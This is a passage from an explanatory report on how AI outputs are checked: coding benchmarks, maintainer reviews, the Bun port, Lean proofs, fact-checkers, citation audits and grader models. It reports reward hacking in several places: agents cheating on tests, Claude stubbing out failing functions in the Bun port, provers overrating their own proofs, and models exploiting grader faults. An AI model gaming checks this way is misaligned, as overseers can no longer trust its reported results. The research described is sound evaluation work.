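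The projects' developers wrote these tests to check particular fixes, so the tests may be a poor check on other solutions to the same problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two groups then reviewed them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

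Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task never mentioned. Others barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The agents' review found tests this weak in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low because nobody examined the unflagged tasks as closely.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Leading models' pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the best model solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of those passes may be good solutions that happened to match an unstated requirement, but the score alone doesn't show which. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

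### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Programmers expect each other's code to do more than pass tests. In an open-source project, maintainers review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project's main code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR paid four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them which changes were AI-written.

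The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions were partly a matter of taste or luck. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the models' results to match. Even after this adjustment, the models produced changes good enough to merge on a share of tasks about 24 percentage points lower than the share on which they passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Few of the changes that failed the tests were valid. The maintainers looked at 31 of them, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution to only one of those tasks.

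Maintainers rejected some of the passing programs because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so not all of the rejected half were wrong. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on many tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but maintainers often rejected that code on quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

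The models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives results for later ones. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, asked maintainers of 36 projects to write 150 tasks and their own criteria for merging a solution. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Developers have since released stronger models, and Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

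In one of the tasks, Opus 4.8 wrote code that worked but was still unacceptable. The task was to write a helper function that adds the word "warning:" to a message and sends it to the program's error output. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and wrote the others directly to the error output. The user sees the right text, so any test of the program's current output would pass. But if somebody later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go to the file.

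Cognition also tested its criteria before using them. Each task's author tried to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, and then tried to write a valid but unusual solution that the criteria would reject. The benchmark also checks any tests the agent writes by running them on the original, unfixed code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes on broken code gives no evidence that the fix works.

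### The Bun port

Most software projects have no complete statement of what the program should do, which is why weak tests and unstated requirements are so common. Rewriting an existing program in another programming language is an exception, because the old program already produces an output for every input and the new one mostly has to match it.

Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

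Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Rust and Zig versions. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made about 1.39 million separate checks. Each failure gave the agents a specific fault to fix, and they could look up the intended behaviour in the corresponding Zig file. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Other Claude instances reviewed the changes along the way.

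Weaker checks were easier to satisfy. Earlier, when the goal was only to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. Sumner had to tell the reviewing models to reject such workarounds, and before merging the new version he confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped.

Every test passed, and users still found faults. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, which are things that worked in the old version and not in the new one. All of them now have fixes. Two of them show what the tests had missed:

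- **A vanishing instruction.** In Zig, an `assert` command runs the code inside it in every version of the program. Rust's similar-looking `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of the version that users receive. One such command contained a necessary step, so the feature that updates a web page during editing sometimes failed for users but worked for developers.
- **A temporary number.** Claude set the size of a memory block to 64 as a placeholder, where the Zig code used a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects went over the limit.

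The old program was also an imperfect standard. The agents had copied a small counting error from the Zig code, and the lower filename limit made it possible for real projects to trigger it. Sumner wanted the rewrite because the Zig version had so many memory faults. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig release. Some differences between the two programs are therefore improvements, and somebody has to judge which ones.

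Since the port, the team has been running a *fuzzer* on the parts of Bun that read code and data files. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and looks for failures. After 100 billion runs, this testing had led to around 15 proposed fixes. That is reassuring about those parts, but 100 billion runs cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs they could receive.

### Proving a program correct

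A proof can cover every input. The programmer writes a specification as a theorem about the program, and a proof assistant checks the proof in the same way as it checks mathematics. According to the Lean project, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean. The translation passed the test suite, and the AI then proved this theorem about it:

decompress(compress(d, l), m) = d, whenever the size of d is at most m

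Here d is any data, l is the compression level, and m is the largest output the user will allow. If you compress any data at any level and then decompress it with a large enough limit, you get exactly the original data back without an error. This is the property that `unpack` failed, and the proof establishes it for every possible text.

But the theorem leaves out much of what people want from a compression library. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a pair of functions that copied their input would satisfy it. It also doesn't require the standard zlib format, so a library that used a private format and couldn't exchange files with any other program would satisfy it too. The tests are better evidence on both points.

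The theorem also covers only data that this same library has compressed. A decompressor often receives files from strangers, some damaged and some designed to cause harm, and the theorem does not guarantee how it will handle them. Further theorems could fill some of these gaps, for example by stating that the function rejects every invalid file. But somebody has to think of each requirement first, and proving one theorem does not show that another is missing.

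The theorem also doesn't cover speed or memory use. It concerns only the result of a calculation, so a version that compressed photographs too slowly to be useful could still satisfy it. As with con-leche, the compiler could introduce faults into the program that users run, and a real computer can run out of memory partway through the calculation.

Engineers have found ways to make proofs apply more directly to the program that runs, but each relies on other software. SampCert, a set of tools for adding random noise to data to protect privacy, uses a purpose-built converter instead of Lean's compiler, so users have to trust the converter. Microsoft is verifying a Rust version of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. It uses a tool called Aeneas to translate the engineers' Rust code into Lean, so the proof holds for the Rust code only if the translation is accurate.

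AI is making such proofs much faster to produce. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for financial contracts. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, instead of an estimated five to six months without AI, though some of the harder steps still needed human ideas. As proofs take less effort, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work.

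### Passing the check without doing the task

All of these methods become less reliable when the agent writing the code tries to pass the check instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

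*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Agents may cheat more or less often in everyday work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, but a range this wide suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal when tests are the only check.

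An agent's instructions and surroundings also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

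A test suite that catches most honest mistakes may catch few solutions that an agent has fitted to the tests it can see. Hiding some tests makes this fitting harder. FrontierCode hides some of its tests, and version 1.1 also gives zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution online. Catching a cheat may not be enough when agents work in teams. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat they had seen, so it seems safer to delete rejected work from the shared record than to leave it there with a label.

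## Checking factual claims against sources

A checker has to compare most of what language models write, such as biographies, with other documents, because it can't be tested like a program or verified like a proof. The usual procedure comes from *FActScore* by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). It splits a text into single claims, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share of claims that the evidence supports.

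### Fifteen claims about Mary I

One of the paper's examples is a four-sentence biography of Mary I of England by a language model. It splits into about fifteen claims:

| Sentence | Claims |
|---|---|
| First | (1) Mary I was Queen of England. (2) Mary I was Queen of Ireland. (3) Mary I's reign began in July 1553. (4) Mary I reigned until her death. |
| Second | (5) Mary I was a daughter of Henry VIII. (6) Mary I's mother was Catherine of Aragon. (7) Catherine of Aragon was Henry VIII's first wife. |
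| Third | (8) Henry VIII annulled his marriage to Catherine of Aragon. (9) The annulment put Mary I's status in doubt. (10) Mary I lost her place in the line of succession. |
| Fourth | (11) Edward VI was Mary I's half-brother. (12) Edward VI succeeded Henry VIII. (13) Edward VI became king in 1547. (14) An official declaration made Mary I illegitimate. (15) Mary I found her illegitimacy humiliating. |

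Each claim has to make sense on its own. The original third sentence mentions "her father", and a search for that phrase would find nothing useful, so the splitter puts the names back. The splitter is usually a language model too, and it may correct a mistake while copying a claim, so the checker never sees the error. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore tells its splitter to copy every claim exactly, however implausible it looks. Claimify, the splitter in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), also identifies sentences that remain ambiguous even in context.

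Next, the checker searches a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, for passages about each claim and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unsettled. An ordinary history of the Tudors would support the first fourteen. Suppose the passages don't mention Mary's feelings, so the fifteenth stays unsettled. The score, called *factual precision*, is then:

supported claims / all claims = 14/15, or about 93%

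The result depends on how strict the checker is. It was Archbishop Cranmer who declared the marriage void, so a pedantic checker could mark claim 8 as contradicted, and the score would fall to 87%.

### What a high score can leave out

The biography is still misleading. It states that Mary lost her place in the succession and that she became queen, but omits that Parliament had put her back in the succession, behind Edward, while Henry was still alive. Without that fact, a reader might conclude that she seized the throne with no legal right to it. The omission does not lower the biography's score, because the score counts only the claims the biography makes. Deleting the claim about humiliation would raise the score to 100%.

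Wei and colleagues, who built a checker called SAFE in 2024, tried to penalise omissions by letting the user choose a number K of true claims that a good answer should contain. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, this gives the answer a second score, its *recall*. An answer with S supported claims has a recall R of S/K, up to a maximum of 1, and the final score combines R with the precision P:

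F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 20, the biography has a precision of 14/15, a recall of 14/20 and a final score of 0.80. Adding six true but trivial facts about Mary's childhood would raise the final score to 0.98, even though the biography would still omit the Act of Parliament.

A better measure has to account for missing facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) lists relevant facts from documents retrieved for the question and measures how much of the list the answer covers, giving more weight to important facts. A person or model still has to decide which facts are important. Models also seem poor at noticing gaps. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI judge scored sound clinical notes 0.961 on average and notes with omissions 0.932. After an automatic search for better instructions made the judge's prompt more than five times as long, the difference between the two scores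 was slightly smaller.

### How accurate the checkers are

In the original study, freelancers checked AI-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. To save money, Min and colleagues then had language models do the labelling, and the best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores. But an average can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong, if false acceptances and false rejections cancel out.

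Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, tested the individual verdicts of several checkers on FaStFact-Bench, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes as 400 long answers with human annotations. SAFE checks each claim with repeated Google searches. VeriScore skips opinions and other unverifiable statements, and VeriFastScore is a faster version with a specially trained model. EAVer, the researchers' own checker, groups related claims and searches only when its confidence is low.

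| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | none | 42.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% |

Even the best of these accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. VeriScore looks much better in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), where it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The two results are compatible. If 95% of claims are true, a checker that accepts 95% of the true claims and half of the false ones will be right about 97% of what it accepts.

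Checkers do worse on the technical claims in AI-written research reports, and they make different mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that SAFE gave the right verdict on 55.9% of such claims. It recognised only 40.6% of the supported ones, because it relies on short search extracts, which rarely contain the evidence for a technical claim. The researchers' own checker reads whole documents and was right 83.4% of the time with the same underlying model, GPT-4.1, and 87.2% with GPT-5. The published figures imply that SAFE accepted about a fifth of the unsupported claims and the new checker slightly more, so the improvement came from recognising more of the supported claims.

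Finding the right evidence seems to be the hardest step. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models evidence chosen by human annotators instead of search results, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. Bad evidence can be worse than none. On social-media claims about the climate, the same models were 19 to 24 points less accurate with search results than with the claim alone. The wording of those claims partly gives away the right label, which inflates the claim-alone scores, but a frontier model also did worse with the search results.

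Even expert judgments can be an unreliable ground truth for claims in research reports. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to check claims in their own fields and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of these right. Of the 143 claims, 120 contained a planted error and 23 did not, so in at least 33 of their 56 mistakes, the specialists must have accepted a claim that contained an error. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and arguments of AI checkers.

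### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation is a form of disclosed reasoning because it shows the reader where a claim is supposed to come from, but its presence may be weak evidence that the claim is supported. In Perplexity's biographies from 2023, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. If a reader had trusted only the cited sentences, a and b in the acceptance formula would have been almost equal, so the reader would have learned little about which sentences were supported.

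Some of the sources that AI models cite do not exist. A program can test for this in seconds by opening the link and, if that fails, looking for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this for ten models and agents, most of them from 2025, in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Between 5% and 18% of the links failed, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy either, so they had probably never existed. The researchers call these figures lower bounds, but they could be too high, because a real page that went offline without being archived would also count as invented. The problem seems fairly easy to fix, since the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% when the researchers gave three models a link checker. Invented citations have ended up in legal filings when nobody checked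 them, and a New York lawyer was sanctioned for some in 2023.

Other sources exist but do not support the claim, which a checker can discover only by reading them. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations by AI agents answering biomedical questions. Only 0.7% did not lead to a source. Of the rest, one AI judge rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and a second judge from a different model family rated 10.6% that way. One agent wrote that a Covid-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective and cited an ophthalmology study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right and the agent had named the correct trial, so checking the claim alone would not have exposed the bad citation.

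Citations in longer AI-written reports did worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, 11 of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For those 11, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of claims supported. When the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

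These figures may be too harsh. The test applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a source can fail on a sentence it was never meant to support. The AI judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about.

A model can also quote a real source selectively, which is the hardest fault to detect because the source does contain what the model reports. For example, Rao and colleagues found that deep research agents, which run many searches to write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. A model could cite these figures accurately and leave the reader thinking that such agents are generally less reliable. But the 10.7% combines just two agents. Google's invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models.

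A checker has to read well beyond the quoted sentence to notice this. If the source itself is one-sided or out of date, the checker needs other sources too. Project VAIL's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* warns that such errors are often found only by careful manual checking, if at all. None of the three citation audits measured how common these errors are.

### Checking the facts in a model's reasoning

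Models also state facts while reasoning towards an answer, and a checker can look these up in the same way. In *Thinking to Recall* (March 2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, with 100 attempts at each question and no web access. Recalling related facts often helped the model. For example, it named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the answer right after listing the kings in order.

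The researchers extracted the facts from each attempt and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then had Gemini check each remaining fact, this time with web search. An attempt counted as clean if all its facts were correct. On the first set of questions, SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean attempts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of attempts containing at least one wrong fact. On the second, EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

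Question difficulty could explain this, since a model that knows little about a subject is likely to invent facts and to get the answer wrong. So the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean and ten faulty attempts, and dropped those that the model always or never answered correctly. For each remaining question, they plotted the success rate of the faulty attempts against that of the clean ones. If wrong facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so faulty attempts still tended to succeed less often than clean attempts at the same question.

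The difference seems much smaller after accounting for difficulty. If the fitted lines pass close to zero, attempts with wrong facts have a success rate about 15% lower in relative terms, compared with 36% and 55% in the uncorrected figures. Some of the remaining difference may be an artefact, because chance variation in the clean success rates, some of which are based on only ten attempts, also flattens a fitted line. The comparison also doesn't prove that the wrong facts caused the wrong answers, because on some attempts the model may have recalled the subject badly and got both wrong.

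Selecting only clean attempts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. More than half of that gain comes from selecting attempts that state any facts at all, correct or not. A wrong fact in the reasoning is a good reason to doubt the answer, but correct facts are only weak evidence that it is right, since most clean attempts on SimpleQA-Verified still ended in a wrong answer.

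### Wrong sources, missing sources and opinions

Factual precision measures agreement with a source, and the source may be wrong. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that said a film had won its director "various" awards for a debut, but a table on Wikipedia listed only one. A checker that found the sentence but not the table would accept the error.

Some true claims have no source that a checker can find. Perplexity wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which his Wikipedia page did not mention. Perplexity may have invented this, or the page may have left it out. Gekhman and colleagues told their checker to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence, so some of the "wrong" facts in their study may be true but obscure. Labelling such claims unsettled is more honest, but it leaves the reader to decide whether to rely on them. In a research report, a claim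 may also draw on several papers, so that no single passage supports it.

AI outputs can also contain opinions. Perplexity's biography of Chadwick Boseman, for example, predicted that his achievements would prove heroic, in words copied from a *Guardian* writer without attribution. No source can establish that they will, and a checker could confirm that the writer said so only if the biography had presented it as his view. VeriScore reasonably leaves opinions out of its score, but the score then covers only part of the text. A report that recommends a medical treatment could score 100% on its facts even if the recommendation does not follow from them.

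## Using AI models to grade AI outputs

Deciding whether a recommendation follows from the facts requires reading and judging the whole argument, not just searching for sources. Developers increasingly leave this to a *grader model*, a language model that judges another model's output. In seconds, it can assess nearly anything that people can write. But it has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so it can accept a wrong answer because the answer is plausible, just as a person can.

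### Scoring a whole answer

The simplest design gives one verdict on the whole output:

1. A program puts the question and the answer into a prompt, along with instructions for judging and a reference answer if there is one.
2. The grader writes a short assessment that ends in a score, perhaps from 1 to 10.
3. The program reads the score and accepts the answer if it reaches a set threshold.

The reward models in RLHF produce only a number, without a written assessment. In both cases, raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate b but also lowers a, the share of correct answers accepted. Some developers show the grader two answers and ask which is better. This method needs no threshold, but it still selects a wrong answer when both are wrong.

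A grader that gives only a single verdict can also miss bad reasoning. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The answer is right, but the same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. A grader that only compares the final answer with a reference will accept the first case, and if its verdict serves as a training reward, the model learns a bad method. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and, when checking proofs, often accept ones with obvious flaws.

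### Grading with a rubric

A *rubric* is a written list of what a good answer must contain or avoid. An expert usually writes it in advance, the grader decides how well the answer meets each criterion, and a program combines the results. The DeepSeek rubric for proofs assigns 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound logic but minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes StructVRM, a system that scores each part of a multi-part question separately, so a model gets credit for the parts it solved.

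Rubrics make a verdict easier to dispute, because a reader can point to the item the grader got wrong, but the total score can still mislead. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, using the rubrics it would apply to an employee. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met mainly the easier criteria, so 65% doesn't mean that about two-thirds of the work was done.

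FrontierCode avoids this by making some criteria essential. But a rubric, like the theorem about zlib, covers only the requirements its author included.

### Scoring each step

A grader can also judge a solution one step at a time, which would catch the crossed-out sixes. Such a grader is called a *process reward model*. Uesato and colleagues studied the idea in 2022, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made it widely known. The grader reads the problem and the solution so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. A program then combines the estimates, for example by multiplying them. Ten steps at 0.97 each give 0.74. If one of them drops to 0.3, the product falls to 0.23, and the reader can see which step to check.

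"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested whether graders learn better from verdicts on each step than from a single verdict on the whole solution. It trained several graders on the same sets of solutions, changing only the labels. Some graders learned from a larger step-scoring model's verdict on every step, others from that model's single verdict on the whole solution, and others from whether the final answer was right. Each grader then had to pick the best of 500 solutions to each problem. The graders trained on steps did clearly better, whatever the amount of training data. The larger model's whole-solution verdicts also worked better than checking final answers, as one would expect if some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

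Step labels are expensive when people have to write them. Math-Shepherd, a method that "Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision" describes, produces them automatically. It cuts a solution off after step t, has a model finish it N times, and gives the step this score:

score of step t = (number of continuations that reach the right final answer) / N

If six of eight continuations reach the right answer after step 3 and only one of eight does after step 4, step 4 is probably a mistake. But this success rate measures how likely the model is to solve the problem from that point, which is not quite the same as whether the step was valid. For example, simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the sixes is invalid, but it gives the correct value, 1/4. Nearly every continuation will then reach the right answer, so the invalid step gets a nearly perfect score. A valid first step in a very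 hard problem may score near zero because the model can't finish the problem from there.

Labels are even harder to define when an agent is booking a trip or running an experiment, since it may be unclear whether a single action was right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that step graders also bring back problems that checking by program had removed, because they are opaque and a model can learn to exploit them. It proposes checking each step with a program instead, using rules about what kind of result the step must produce. Those checks fully cover a step's structure, but a result with the right form can still be the wrong number. Kamoi and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches by training a grader on steps labeled by formal verification tools.

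### A prover and a verifier that is itself checked

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. It writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check, so its training depended on a grader. Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 contest problems and had a model draft proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs on the three-level rubric. Training then went through these stages:

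1. **Train a verifier.** It reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.
2. **Check its reasons.** A verifier can earn that full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the fault. So experts also rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward is now multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.
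3. **Train a prover.** It writes a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and the verifier's score forms most of its reward.
4. **Repeat.** The better prover writes proofs that are harder to check, and these become training material for the next verifier.

On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 once its reward included the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier also produced those figures, so they partly reflect the verifier's training to earn high ratings from it. The verifier's scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before.

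Self-assessment was necessary because the prover tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the assessment. The assessment earns its full share only if its score matches the verifier's and its reasons hold up:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Highest possible reward |
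|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model therefore gets some reward for admitting a failure and none for bluffing, though it does best by finding and fixing the faults before finishing. This assumes that the verifier is right. If it misses a flaw, a wrong proof with a confident assessment can earn the full reward of 1.

In the last two rounds of training, people no longer labelled the new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every analysis that reported a fault. If enough analyses agreed on the lowest score and survived review, the proof got that score. If the system found no genuine fault, it labelled the proof correct. It discarded the remaining cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues say these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But the meta-verifier reviews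 only the faults the verifier reports, so if the verifier consistently overlooks some kind of error, proofs containing it will enter the next round of training labelled correct.

For the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Human experts found that it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs.

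This is strong evidence because experts did the grading. The paper's claim that the model beats GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems has weaker support, because DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well on it.

### Drawing answers until one passes

Searches like this one use the grader to improve answers as well as judge them. In the simplest version, a model generates answers to a question until the grader accepts one. It may seem that a poor model could do as well as a good one if it had enough attempts.

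On each draw, the model produces a correct answer that the grader accepts with probability ap, and a wrong answer that it accepts with probability b(1 − p). Call the sum of these A. With probability 1 − A the grader rejects the answer and the model tries again. The chance that the process ends with a correct answer is therefore:

ap + (1 − A)ap + (1 − A)²ap + … = ap / A = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Drawing new answers until the grader accepts one ensures that the user gets an accepted answer, but that answer is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first draw. Suppose 5% of answers are correct, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 draws, it accepts about 48 of the 50 correct answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the grader would have to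 accept fewer than 0.6% of wrong answers.

The derivation assumes that every draw has the same chance of being correct. When some questions are harder than others, resampling can make the accepted answers much less accurate. For example, a model might get half the questions right 90% of the time and never get the other half right. With the same grader and one answer per question, about 89% of the accepted answers are correct, because the grader rejects most of the answers to the impossible questions. If the model keeps trying until every question has an accepted answer, all the accepted answers to the impossible questions are wrong, and the share correct falls to about 49%. Giving up after a few rejections avoids much of this loss.

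### When graders make the same mistakes

Since drawing more answers doesn't help, an alternative is to check each answer with more graders. Suppose three graders each miss 20% of errors, and a program accepts an answer only if all three accept it. Together they miss 0.8% of errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, but 20%, the same as a single grader, if they all miss the same errors.

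The difference is very large when most answers are wrong. If, as before, 5% of answers are correct and each grader accepts 95% of the correct ones, three fully independent graders would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct to about 85%, while three that always agree would leave it at 20%.

Real graders probably fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small overlap in the errors they miss can greatly raise their combined miss rate. Suppose three graders each miss 20% of errors, including the same 5%, and their misses on the rest are independent. Together they miss about 5.4% of errors, nearly seven times the rate if all their misses were independent. Adding a hundred more graders that miss the same 5% would not bring the combined rate below 5%.

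The 64 checks in DeepSeek's search all came from one model, which had also written the proofs. Repeating a check removes the mistakes a model makes by chance, such as overlooking a missing case that it notices on the next reading, but not the mistakes it makes every time. Graders from different companies may share fewer mistakes, but they are trained on much of the same text, so a developer should measure how often they miss the same errors before multiplying their miss rates. That requires a set of answers already known to be wrong.

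### What graders favour

AI graders can rate their own outputs too highly, a bias called *self-preference*. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 models for this bias and found that greater capability did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse. Epoch AI's follow-up study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

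The effect varies in strength. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters judge the same stories. They favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. But a judge's character did shift its scores on identical stories, so a 7 from one grader may not mean the same as a 7 from another. Bias is harder to establish with stories because they have no ground truth, and a model that prefers its own story may be right that it is better.

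Graders can also give higher scores to answers that are longer or sound more confident. Reward models can learn from human raters to give confident answers higher scores, and a rubric that gives a point for each relevant fact favours long answers unless it also deducts points for errors and padding. A developer can measure either bias by writing a longer or more confident version of a wrong answer and having the grader score both. The new version is no more correct, so any rise in the score is bias. A developer can also test whether a grader favours whichever answer comes first by swapping the order of two answers.

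These biases do more harm once a model is trained on the grader's scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the scores of a process reward model can exploit its systematic faults, raising their scores without improving their reasoning. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers has a similar effect even without training. Suppose one answer in 200 is wrong but contains something that earns it the top score. A user who draws a single answer will rarely see one of these. Among 500 answers, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%, and the grader will then choose it.

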